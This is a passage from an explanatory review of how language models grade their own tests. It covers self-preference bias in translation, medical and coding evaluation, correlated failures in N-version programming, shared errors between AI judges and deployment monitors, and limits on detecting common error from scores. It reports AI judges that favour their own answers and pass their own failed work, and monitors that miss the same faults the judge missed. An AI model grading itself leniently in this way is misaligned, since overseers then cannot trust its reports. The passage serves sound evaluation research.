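| Wrote and marked the test | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two sources of bias compound, because all three models showed significantly more self-bias when they both wrote and marked the test than when they only wrote it. However, Gemini and GPT showed even more self-bias when they only marked. The researchers put these results in an appendix and warn that they are not directly comparable, because the texts differed.

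The results therefore show that a model's test of itself becomes more biased if the model also marks it. Except perhaps for Claude, they don't show that a model already marking its own work gains more by also writing the questions. A cleaner experiment would keep one model's texts and all their translations, and change only the judge.

Self-bias also varied between languages. Gemini had none when translating from Kurdish (0.005), which Xu and colleagues attribute to Kurdish being better represented in training data than the other three languages. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT and Claude favoured themselves on Kurdish (−0.150 and −0.425). No model's self-bias was larger than 0.15 when translating from English into Bemba or Aymara. For these translations, the models wrote their test texts in English, which all of them do well.

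The researchers repeated the experiment with chatbot prompts, having each model write open-ended questions and mark the answers. With prompts in Bemba, self-bias was −0.385 for Gemini, −0.218 for GPT and −0.180 for Claude. In English, it was close to zero for Gemini and Claude. Xu and colleagues describe self-bias as near zero in widely used languages, but that isn't quite right for GPT, whose self-bias in English was −0.205, about the same as in Bemba.

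### Why a model does well on its own test

One possible cause is that a model avoids texts it can't translate. In the main experiment, each model wrote a text and a reference translation together. When the models wrote only the text, the translations got worse. The average MetricX-QE score, which is higher for worse translations, rose from 2.73 to 8.49 for Gemini's Bemba texts but only from 3.89 to 4.07 for Claude's. A model that must also supply a translation seems to write texts it can handle, much as the models in Liang and colleagues' study could do well by asking themselves easier questions.

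But an easy text helps every translator, so it biases the ranking only if it is easier for the model that wrote it than for the others. Self-bias also persisted when the models wrote no translations. On Bemba it was −0.253 for GPT and −0.763 for Claude, slightly more than before. Avoiding difficult texts is therefore probably not the main cause of self-bias.

Xu and colleagues put more weight on the habits of each model. Although the topics were random, each model's texts in Bemba or Aymara resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts. A model may find its own habitual phrases easier to translate. In extreme cases, 22.3 per cent of Gemini's texts and 5.8 per cent of GPT's, the writing broke down into repetition. One of Gemini's Aymara texts, about mobile phones, repeats a single word dozens of times, but Gemini's translation leaves the repetition out and reads like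 an ordinary paragraph.

Gemini's advantage on such texts was fairly small. It kept the repetition 90 per cent of the time when translating its own broken Aymara texts, compared with 94 per cent for the other two models. Breakdowns can't explain why Claude had the most self-bias when it did both jobs, because none of its texts broke down in this way.

The third proposed cause is that a model recognises its own output and scores it more highly. Xu and colleagues took this from earlier research and did not test it.

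### How far varied texts help

If repetitive texts cause self-bias, more varied ones should reduce it. Xu and colleagues selected the 50 most similar texts, the 50 most varied, and 50 at random from each model's 200 texts in Bemba and Aymara. With MetricX-QE as the judge, the varied texts produced significantly less self-bias than the similar ones. It shrank from −0.240 to −0.170 for Gemini and from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT, and it disappeared for Claude.

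The improvement was smaller when the models also marked the translations:

| Texts | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 most alike | −0.400 | −0.280 | −0.685 |
| 50 at random | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
| 50 most varied | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

A tester would normally start with something like the random set. For GPT and Claude, replacing it with the most varied texts made almost no difference. One would expect this if most of their self-bias came from marking, since selecting different texts doesn't change the judge.

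Xu and colleagues still consider the method useful in two situations. One is when a strong model tests much weaker ones. Gemini, GPT and Claude all ranked three open-weight models in the same order on Bemba, with Gemma 3 first, Mistral Large second and Qwen 3 third. None of the judges was ranking itself, so the result mainly shows that they agree when differences in quality are large.

The other is when the models write in a language they know well, but then a test may not distinguish between them at all. For translation from Chinese into English, Gemini gave itself 6.000 out of 6 and each of the others 5.998. Each model still gave itself the highest score, but the differences were too small to matter.

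### When the peers are biased too

The formula treats the other models' verdicts as a stand-in for the truth, and those models have biases of their own. Suppose that three translations of a text are equally good. Gemini and GPT each put their own first and leave the other two tied for second. Claude is perfectly fair and ties all three for first. The formula then gives:

Claude: 1 − (2 + 2) / 2 = −1

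Gemini: 1 − (2 + 1) / 2 = −0.5

GPT's result is the same as Gemini's, so the only fair judge appears to be the most biased. This happens because a judge that moves its own translation up also moves the others down. Claude's −0.550 may therefore partly reflect Gemini and GPT favouring their own translations, and the formula can't separate that from Claude's own bias.

The general finding is more reliable than the estimated size of any one model's bias. If no model's test favoured that model, we would have no reason to expect all three averages to be negative. The result for test-writing is also somewhat more reliable because MetricX-QE marked every translation, so no model could favour its own work as a judge.

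Peer models may also be biased towards certain other models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges prefer models that behave like them. A panel with many models related to the one being ranked would then rank it too highly, which would hide some of its self-bias. Xu and colleagues accept that human rankings would be a stronger reference, but note that human judges are hardest to find for the languages in which automatic tests would be most useful.

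### Measuring against a human test

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, used tests that people had written as the reference. They studied models that write questions together with an answer key, so the key does the judge's work. Because one test may be harder than another, they first calculate a relative score:

relative score = (the model's accuracy on a test) / (the average accuracy of a set of reference models on that test)

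self-bias = (relative score on the model's own test) − (relative score on the human test)

A positive self-bias means that the model does relatively better on its own test than on the human test. For example, if a model scores 66 per cent on its own test, where the reference models average 60, its relative score is 1.1. If it scores the average on the human test, its self-bias is 0.1. Across seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, self-bias averaged 0.103 for mathematics and 0.058 for language understanding.

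Yuan and colleagues then looked for the sources of this bias:

- To measure the effect of style, they had each model reword human questions and kept the human answers.
- To measure the effect of subject matter, they used the model's own questions, with OpenAI's o3-mini standing in for people to reword and answer them.
- To measure the effect of wrong answers in the key, they had the model write a key for human questions.

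Wrong answers in the key had by far the largest effect, accounting for 67 per cent of the three effects' combined total in mathematics and 80 per cent in language understanding. A model that has the wrong formula for the volume of a cone will put a wrong answer in the key, give the same wrong answer in the test, and get the mark. The percentages are approximate because the three effects overlap. In mathematics the effects add up to 0.137, more than the self-bias they are meant to explain. But the percentages support the suspicion in Xu and colleagues' appendix that a model gains more from marking its own work than from choosing the questions.

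A human test isn't a perfect reference either. Some models appeared biased against themselves, and Yuan and colleagues traced this to the human tests, whose questions were probably in those models' training data. A model that has seen the human questions does too well on them, so its own test looks harsh by comparison.

Their remedy, Silencer, has several models correct one another. The models pool their ideas for topics, reword one another's questions, and reconsider each answer in the answer key after seeing the others' answers and reasoning. Silencer then combines the tests, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the combined results.

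For mathematics, most of the reduction in self-bias came from combining tests. The three corrections reduced it from 0.121 to 0.100, combining the tests reduced it to 0.022, and the weighting reduced it to 0.014. Across all tasks and methods, the average correlation with results from human tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. Silencer uses about 30 per cent more tokens, the units of text by which providers usually charge.

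Combining tests dilutes each model's peculiarities, but a mistake that most of the models make will remain in the combined results. The weighting could increase that mistake's influence, because a test that was right where the others were wrong would agree less with the combined results and so count for less.

### Separating favouritism from good work

A judge that gives itself the highest score may simply have written the best answer. It may also be generous to everyone. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate these possibilities with a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a score. In simplified form:

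judge's score = a + b × (human score) + c (if the answer is the judge's own) + d (if the answer comes from a related model)

Here *a* measures how generously the judge scores in general, *b* how closely it follows the human scores, *c* its self-bias, and *d* its bias towards models from the same family. Suppose *a* and *d* are 0, *b* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.25. If people give 0.5 to both the judge's own answer and another model's, the judge will give 0.65 to its own and 0.40 to the other.

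The researchers collected 5,364 answers from nine models, and three trained people rated each one. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers even after a regression accounted for answer quality, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from other models in their own families. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers more harshly than those of other models. The effects were small, at around 0.02 on a scale where most averages fell between 0.9 and 1. But the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about that size, so self-bias could decide which of them came first.

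This method depends on the human scores. All three raters agreed 81 per cent of the time, but agreement corrected for chance averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect, partly because most answers got similar high scores. If the judge detects a real difference in quality that people miss, the regression may count that as self-bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the human scores with those of models from other families, so errors by the human raters are a less likely explanation, though people and models may share a preference.

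### Newer models

Studies from 2026 have tested newer models for self-bias, mostly in marking. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions that American doctors had asked while treating patients. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote which. The study uses the same calculation as Xu and colleagues but reverses the sign, so a positive number means self-bias.

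All eight models favoured their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other models did, out of a possible seven. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A panel of eight reduces the effect of biased peers, because a judge that moves its own answer up one place pushes down only one of the seven others.

Comparing how a model and its peers rank its answers prevents some misreadings. Claude Opus 5 put its own answer above 99.4 per cent of the competing ones, but the panel as a whole also ranked it first, and its self-bias was a more ordinary 0.97. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points out of 5 lower than the other judges did, but it was even stricter with other models' answers and ranked its own 2.22 places higher than the other judges did.

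Doctors have not yet finished reviewing the answers, so a judge might sometimes be right to prefer its own. In simulated patient consultations, the average self-bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places depending on conversation length.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the self-preference measured in earlier studies was uncertainty. A model that gets a hard question wrong may also be unable to tell which of two answers is better, and will sometimes pick its own by chance. As a control, they replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally poor one from another model, and the judges often picked that one too. On average, this effect accounted for 89.6 per cent of the self-preference in four earlier experiments.

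A small but statistically significant bias remained in German-to-English translation. Gemma 2 9B, for example, favoured its own inferior translations 8 percentage points more than comparable ones by other models. Without the control, the difference had been 23 points. Most of the models in this study were much older and smaller than those Ansari and colleagues tested.

Uncertainty is a less convincing explanation of Xu and colleagues' results. A judge that ranked Bemba translations at random would, on average, place its own in the middle. A weak translator would then look biased towards itself and a strong one biased against itself, but random ranking would not make all three models appear to favour themselves.

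None of these newer studies also has models write the questions. The evidence on models writing tests, and on one model both writing and marking them, still comes from models released by 2025.

### Recognition or familiarity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had earlier linked self-preference to a model's ability to recognise its own writing. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated those experiments on news summaries with their control, the effect reversed. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured other models' worse summaries over their own by about 18 to 23 percentage points.

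A model's ability to recognize its own output could still matter in other settings. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that self-bias was greater in models that were better at identifying their own output. Self-bias was less closely related to how predictable the text was to the judge, the usual measure of familiarity.

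When Ansari and colleagues told judges which model wrote each answer on 200 of their questions, average self-bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. It should have risen if recognition were the main cause. Hiding the names is therefore not much of a safeguard.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in writing style by having ten models choose sets of 20 story elements from the same list of 200 sentences. The models then scored their own and one another's sets, and seven of the ten gave higher average scores to their own. But no self-bias remained after the researchers accounted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that mostly used only two neighbouring scores.

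They then labelled some sets "your own selection" and others as the work of another language model, whether or not the label was true. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. This seems to conflict with the effect of names in the medical study, but a judge that sees "GPT-5.6 Sol" may not recognise the name as its own.

The two studies suggest that self-bias can come from a familiar style, even if the judge doesn't identify it as its own, and from a label identifying the text as the judge's. A tester can easily remove the label, for instance by having the model mark its answer in a new conversation. Removing the style is harder. Xu and colleagues suggest having another model reword the texts, but note that this may introduce that model's biases.

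### What translation can show about safety tests

A safety test usually has to show whether a model did something unacceptable, but a translation ranking shows only which model did better. Suppose three chatbots all encourage a user's delusion, and every judge gives all three a perfect score. Every verdict is wrong, but the chatbots tie for first place on every test, so the formula gives each a self-bias of zero.

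Writing safety tests may also differ from writing translation tests, because safety tests, unlike translation tests, are often designed to make the model fail. A model that writes its own test might not come up with situations in which it behaves badly, which would favour it. But a search guided by the model's own bad answers, like GPT-4.1's in *SpecEval*, could make the test harder on that model than on others. We can't tell from the results for Bemba and Aymara which effect would be stronger. The repetitive writing that Xu and colleagues found should matter less, since developers usually write safety tests in languages the models handle well.

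The evidence on marking is more applicable, because it includes tasks closer to safety. Pombal and colleagues found that a judge can be biased toward its own answers even when it applies a precise criterion. For criteria that a program could check, they compared how often each judge wrongly passed its own failed answers with how often it passed those of unrelated models. On coding problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failed answers as theirs. The ratio is so large partly because GPT-5 made few mistakes about other models' code. It was lower among problems of similar difficulty, though mostly still well above 1. On simple instructions such as "no commas", only two of twelve judges showed a clear self-bias.

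They also examined HealthBench, a test of medical advice with criteria written by people. GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points more out of 100 than a panel of other models did, after adjusting for how strictly it marks in general. Self-bias was stronger for criteria about what an answer should not do and about referring emergencies than for criteria about accuracy. This is a concern for safety tests, which contain many criteria of the first two kinds. Llama models showed no such bias on HealthBench, so the problem depends on which model is the judge.

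A majority vote among several judges reduced self-bias but did not remove it. The HealthBench comparison probably understates the problem, because the reference panel included a model from every family under test.

A tester could measure self-bias in a safety test by changing one role at a time. Suppose model A writes scenarios about delusions, responds to them, and marks 20 per cent of its own conversations as encouraging the user. If model B marks the same conversations and the figure is 35 per cent, the 15-point difference comes from the marking. If B then writes new scenarios for A, marks those conversations too, and the figure is 50 per cent, the further 15 points come from the scenarios. The tester would still have to read some of the conversations to find out whether A's marking was too lenient or B's too strict.

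## Why a generator and a judge can fail together

Using a second model to grade the first model's test removes the first model's preference for its own work. It catches the first model's other mistakes only if the second model doesn't make them too. Engineers have argued over a similar assumption since the 1980s, when some proposed writing several versions of critical software.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

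In N-version programming, several teams write programs from one specification without consulting each other, and a majority vote among the programs decides the output. If the teams' mistakes are unrelated, two programs will rarely fail on the same input, so the vote should be far more reliable than any one program. Some engineers also saw this as a way around the oracle problem. A tester could run two versions on a huge number of inputs and treat the output as correct whenever the two agreed, using each program to judge the other.

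*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar points and a list of geometric conditions whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program.

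If failures are independent, the number of inputs on which two or more programs fail should be about:

expected joint failures = n × (1 − P0 − P1)

Here n is the number of inputs, P0 is the chance that no program fails on a given input, and P1 is the chance that exactly one does. Both follow from the programs' separate failure rates. Those rates averaged about 7 failures in 10,000 inputs, and the formula gives about 126 joint failures. The actual number was 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of those too. By chance, the expected number of joint failures for that pair was less than one.

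About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson blame a weak grasp of geometry rather than the specification, which they had revised after an earlier team ran into ambiguities. Programmers can therefore fail together even when the specification is right, because they find the same parts of a problem hard.

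The reference program served as a judge, and it might have contained the same mistakes the programmers made. A fault common to all 28 programs would have gone unrecorded, so the count of joint failures is, if anything, too low.

Critics replied that better development methods and more testing would have removed the common faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson said nobody had shown this. They cited a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind joint failures. They thought this made sense, because errors that programmers commonly make "are also likely to be made by those constructing test data". They were describing the shared blind spot in human testers, long before language models wrote tests.

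They also explain that two programs can fail together without sharing a fault. Some of the joint failures came from faults in unrelated parts of the code that happened to make both programs fail on the same inputs. A later NASA-led study of 20 programs also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson limited their claim to one small program and accepted that voting might still be useful. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, go further, arguing that no experiment can establish independence for software that must almost never fail. They add that the arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to assume it.

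In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents and the original specification. They tried 69 combinations of agent, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

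Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. Among the other 21, 121 of the 210 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs, and 87 of those pairs combined programs from different agents. The most common mistake was a geometric shortcut. Under the specification, programs must check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many calculated the circle through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle containing them.

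Some other failures came from an ambiguity in how to measure an angle. The two readings are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision that the specification requires. Ron and colleagues judged a program wrong if it differed from their reference program, so what counted as a failure in these cases depended on which reading the reference program used.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. But the worst trios failed 419 times, because a vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs make. The experiment used only one specification, which is old and well known, so the models may have learned similar solutions to it in training.

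### When two judges accept the same false claim

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a formula for how often two judges make the same mistake. It uses the term *false agreement* for cases where both judges accept a false claim. In the refund shop, the claim might be "the assistant handled this customer correctly".

Consider only claims that are in fact false. Let p1 be the share that the first judge accepts, p2 the share that the second accepts, and FA the share that both accept. If the errors were independent, FA would equal p1·p2. The covariance of the errors measures the departure from this:

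covariance = FA − p1·p2

The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of an event with probability p is √(p(1−p)), so rearranging gives:

FA = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

For example, let one judge accept 10 per cent of false claims and the other 5 per cent. The first term is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, and the square root is about 0.065. The result depends heavily on the correlation:

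| Correlation of errors | False agreement | Share of the better judge's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible) | 5% | 0% |

False agreement can't exceed 5 per cent, because the better judge accepts no more false claims than that. At that limit, the second judge accepts every false claim the first accepts, so it adds nothing as a check. Each judge's error rate is the same in every row, so a developer who measured the judges separately could not tell which row applied.

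The formula also shows that choosing a judge only for being different can increase false agreement. Suppose the correlation is 0.3, and the developer replaces the better judge with one that accepts 10 per cent of false claims but has a correlation of only 0.2 with the other judge. False agreement rises from 2.5 to 2.8 per cent, because the loss of accuracy outweighs the gain in independence.

### A generator and a judge with the same gaps

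The same formula applies to a generator and a judge. A test catches a problem only if both succeed on it, so a generator and a judge catch more when they succeed on the same problems, whereas two judges are more useful when they fail on different ones.

An invented example shows both the benefit and the cost. Half of the refund assistant's possible faults concern matters that the policy covers, such as late returns, and half concern matters that it omits, such as gifts. For a covered fault, the generator has a 0.9 chance of provoking it and the judge has a 0.9 chance of recognising it. For an omitted fault, both chances are 0.1. Within each class, the two are independent. The share of faults that testing catches is then:

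½ × (0.9 × 0.9) + ½ × (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.41

If the judge instead covered exactly the matters that the generator neglected, testing would catch only 9 per cent:

½ × (0.9 × 0.1) + ½ × (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.09

In both cases the generator provokes half of all faults and the judge can recognise half. If their successes were independent, testing would catch 25 per cent of faults. The matched pair does better because the two components' successes have a correlation of 0.64, so the formula gives 0.25 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.41, or 41 per cent. This is an argument for deriving scenarios and verdicts from the same specification, since provoking a fault doesn't help if the judge can't recognise it.

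As a result, the judge looks much better than it is. The generator provokes 50 per cent of all faults, and the judge recognises 41 of those 50, or 82 per cent, but only half of all faults. If the shop's managers checked the judge's verdicts on the generated conversations, as Bloom did with its own, they would find the 82 per cent, because the sample would contain few of the gift returns that lower the figure.

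The assistant then goes into service with a monitor that applies the same policy. Testing misses 19 per cent of covered faults, and the monitor misses a tenth of those, leaving 1.9 per cent. Testing misses 99 per cent of omitted faults, and the monitor misses nine tenths of those, leaving 89.1 per cent. On average, 45.5 per cent of all faults pass both. If testing and the monitor missed faults independently, their overall miss rates of 59 and 50 per cent would let only 0.59 × 0.50 = 29.5 per cent through. About 98 per cent of the surviving faults are ones that the policy omits.

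These figures are fairly favourable to the monitor because they are based on the assumptions that every remaining fault occurs in use and that the monitor's chance of recognising it doesn't depend on the judge's verdict. If the monitor always repeated the judge's verdict, 50 per cent of faults would survive.

The example can also show the effect of repairing only one side. The table assumes that whichever side is given the omitted rules then performs as well on those faults as on the covered ones, and that the monitor has all the information the judge has.

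| Who learns the omitted rules | Faults caught in testing | Faults that pass both testing and the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 41% | 45.5% |
| The generator only | 45% | 41.9% |
| The judge only | 45% | 5.5% |
| Both | 81% | 1.9% |

During testing, improving only the judge appears to help no more than improving only the generator, and neither appears to help much. In service, improving the judge helps much more, because real customers bring in gifts whether or not the generator included them in its scenarios, and a better judge can recognise the mishandled ones. A shop that measured progress only by the number of faults caught in testing would miss this benefit. Even with the better judge, though, it would find those faults only after a customer had lost a refund.

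### How often language models share errors

Several studies have measured how much real models' errors overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

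| Leaderboard | Expected if models chose wrong answers at random | Observed average |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 12.7% | 42% |

Models agreed more when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9 per cent of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

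The random baseline probably exaggerates the effect somewhat. Question writers make some wrong options tempting, so even unrelated models would tend to pick the same ones. A mistake in the answer key would also make two accurate models appear to share an error. Neither possibility easily explains the extra agreement between models from the same company.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for marking other models' answers. This judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as right when they matched its own. It underestimated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own were wrong. The overestimates were especially large for models from the judge's own company. A developer who uses last year's best model to judge this year's could therefore see less improvement than there was.

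They also had 20 models rate job applicants, which shows how little adding more judges may help. In a simulation, each of 20 employers used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. If the employers had instead picked applicants at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would have missed every interview (0.75 to the power of 20). With the language models, around 20 per cent did. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so this figure doesn't measure only shared error.

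A common precaution is to take the judge from a different company or model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged true and false claims from five datasets covering simple facts, popular misconceptions, reading comprehension and film reviews. To compare families, the researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to read a verdict from each model's internal activity, not from its written answers.

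| Type of probe | Pairing | Correlation of errors | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation for both types of probe, but false agreement barely changed, and for logistic probes it rose slightly. This is mostly because only about half of false agreement came from the formula's correlation term. The rest came from p1·p2, which pairing different families reduces only if the models are also more accurate.

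The comparison was partly unfair to mixed pairs, because two families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, false agreement with logistic probes was 8.4 per cent for both mixed and same-family pairs. With mass-mean probes, mixing families still reduced false agreement by about one percentage point, but the reduction was no longer statistically significant when they compared only models of similar size.

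Individual pairs differed far more than this, with false agreement between 0.5 and 29 per cent. A developer would learn more by measuring a particular pair on labelled examples than by checking which companies made the two models. On average, the second model exposed only about 40 per cent of the more accurate one's errors. The probes shared fewer errors than the models' written verdicts, 9.1 per cent compared with 13.3, but almost entirely because the probes were more accurate.

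Results on code are somewhat more favourable to mixing strong models. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, programs by stronger models failed on more distinctive sets of tests, and the least similar pair was OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models share more errors, but they measured whether two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer, whereas Nogueira and colleagues measured whether two programs fail on the same inputs.

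Nogueira and colleagues also compared ordinary inputs with edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. They counted the tests that two programs both failed and compared this with the number expected by chance. The excess averaged 2.0 standard deviations for ordinary inputs and 3.4 for edge cases. The increase was greatest when the same strong model had written both programs. Testers rely on edge cases to find faults, but a second program would be less useful for judging those cases than for judging ordinary inputs.

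### Consistent answers and shared contradictions

Developers without an answer key often ask a model the same question in several ways and trust the answer if it stays the same. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested this method in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, using questions with known answers from financial exams and reports. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options, rewording the text or translating it, and made three variants of each kind. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered them.

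Consistency was a useful signal. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers with a consistency of at least 0.8 were wrong about 6 per cent of the time, compared with about 34 per cent for less consistent answers. But most answers were consistent, so 60 per cent of all wrong answers were in the group that a developer would trust. For 78 per cent of those, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant, so raising the threshold to perfect consistency left most of them in the trusted group.

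Asking a second model helped less than one might hope. On 4,264 items that both models had answered, the two shared 159 of these consistent errors, which Zhang and colleagues report as three and a half times the roughly 45 expected if the models erred independently. But the 45 seems to refer to shared errors of any kind, of which there were 282, so the actual figure may be about six times. Each question appears several times in altered form, so the result is less certain than the item count suggests. The study is only indirect evidence about judges, because its models answered questions and did not mark anyone's work.

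Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove, without knowing the right answers, that two judges share some errors. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72", so that exactly one of the two is true. A judge that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two judges each accept both claims, they share an error. The fraction of pairs where this happens is called the *consistency floor*, because the rate of false agreement can't be lower.

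Suppose two judges consider 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. The floor is then 6 per cent, while false agreement is 10 per cent. In the other 4 pairs, both judges might accept the false claim and reject the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a shared flip. These verdicts are consistent, so they look the same as correct ones.

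The share of false agreement that the floor accounts for depends on the judges. For the models' written verdicts, it was initially 71 to 98 per cent, depending on the dataset, largely because the models tended to say yes to everything. After the researchers corrected for that tendency, it was 30 to 78 per cent. For probes trained on both claims of each pair, it was 5 to 77 per cent. Training a judge to be consistent reduces its contradictions but doesn't necessarily make it right more often, and the floor then falls faster than the errors do.

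The check's guarantee also holds only if exactly one claim in each pair is true. The researchers built their pairs from existing datasets, but a developer would have to generate pairs for new outputs. The researchers also tested fixed claims rather than text that a model had written itself, and they suspect that errors may be more closely correlated in such text.

For the refund assistant, a tester could ask two judges whether "the assistant was right to refund the brother's card" and whether "the assistant was wrong to refund the brother's card". A careless judge might accept both, and the tester would then know that one of its answers was wrong. Two careful judges that read the policy literally would accept the first claim and reject the second. They would both make the same mistake about gifts, a shared flip that the check can't detect.

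### Simulated users with a common bias

Shared errors can also affect the generator, which may use language models to play the users. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) used models to stand in for people in opinion surveys and tested whether disagreement among the models shows which estimates are wrong. Six models answered 60 questions as if they were randomly chosen people from each of 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared the results with real survey data.

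Fifty-eight per cent of the variation in the errors was common to all six models. Disagreement between the models can't reveal this shared part. If every model overestimates support for some opinion by 15 percentage points, their estimates are as close together as if all were right.

About two thirds of the shared error was also the same in every country. Zerhoudi used real answers from seven countries to estimate this constant error for each question, then subtracted it from the models' estimates for the other five countries. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. The disagreement between the models did not change, because the correction moved every model's estimate by the same amount. As a control, Zerhoudi shuffled the corrections between questions, and the error rose to 24.6 points.

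A constant error also cancels out when a researcher compares two countries, so disagreement was a better guide to errors in differences between countries than in a single country's figures. An estimate that was off by more than ten points had more disagreement than an acceptable one 87 per cent of the time for differences and 71 per cent for single figures. Even so, disagreement was of limited practical use. When Zerhoudi set aside the fifth of the comparisons with the most disagreement for people to check, 55 per cent of the remaining ones with a clear verdict were wrong, down from 64 per cent.

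The study covers single survey answers, not conversations. When a shop compares two versions of its assistant, a bias shared by the simulated customers cancels out only if it affects both versions equally. If all the simulated customers are honest about delivery dates, an assistant that checks the delivery record will look no better than one that accepts whatever customers tell it, so the bias would hide an important difference between them.

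### Why scores alone can't reveal a common error

It is tempting to look for a cleverer statistic that would extract the shared error from the judges' scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that none exists unless somebody adds outside information or further assumptions. They write each judge's score for an answer as a sum:

score = quality + judge's leaning + judge's error

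The quality is the same for every judge. The leaning is how generous a judge generally is on that prompt. The error varies from answer to answer and, for each judge, averages zero over the possible answers.

The proof takes two lines. Choose any quantity h that varies between answers and averages zero. Add h to the quality of each answer and subtract h from every judge's error. All the scores stay exactly the same, because the two changes cancel:

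(quality + h) + leaning + (error − h) = quality + leaning + error

Any statistic that uses only the scores must therefore give the same result in both cases, even though the true quality and the common error differ.

For example, two versions of the refund assistant handle the same gift return. One pays the brother's card, and the other gives the woman store credit. Three judges score both answers out of 10, and two explanations fit their scores equally well:

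| | Pays the brother's card | Gives store credit |
|---|---|---|
| The three judges' scores | 7, 8, 9 | 3, 4, 5 |
| Quality if the judges share no error | 8 | 4 |
| Quality if they share an error | 4 | 8 |
| The shared error in that case | +4 | −4 |

In both explanations, the first judge scores one point lower than the second, and the third scores one point higher than the second. Because the judges disagree by the same amount in both cases, we can't tell from their disagreement whether they ranked the answers in the wrong order.

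The result requires the judges' scores to be on a common scale where adding and subtracting make sense, which raw scores from different models often are not. The proof also allows the common error to take any form. Assuming that the judges' errors are independent would make it possible to estimate them from the scores, but that independence is in doubt. Gorbett and colleagues tried a standard method that relies on such an assumption, and on film reviews it usually underestimated false agreement. They also prove a similar limit for yes-or-no verdicts, because swapping which claim in a pair is true turns a correct agreement into a shared flip without changing any verdict.

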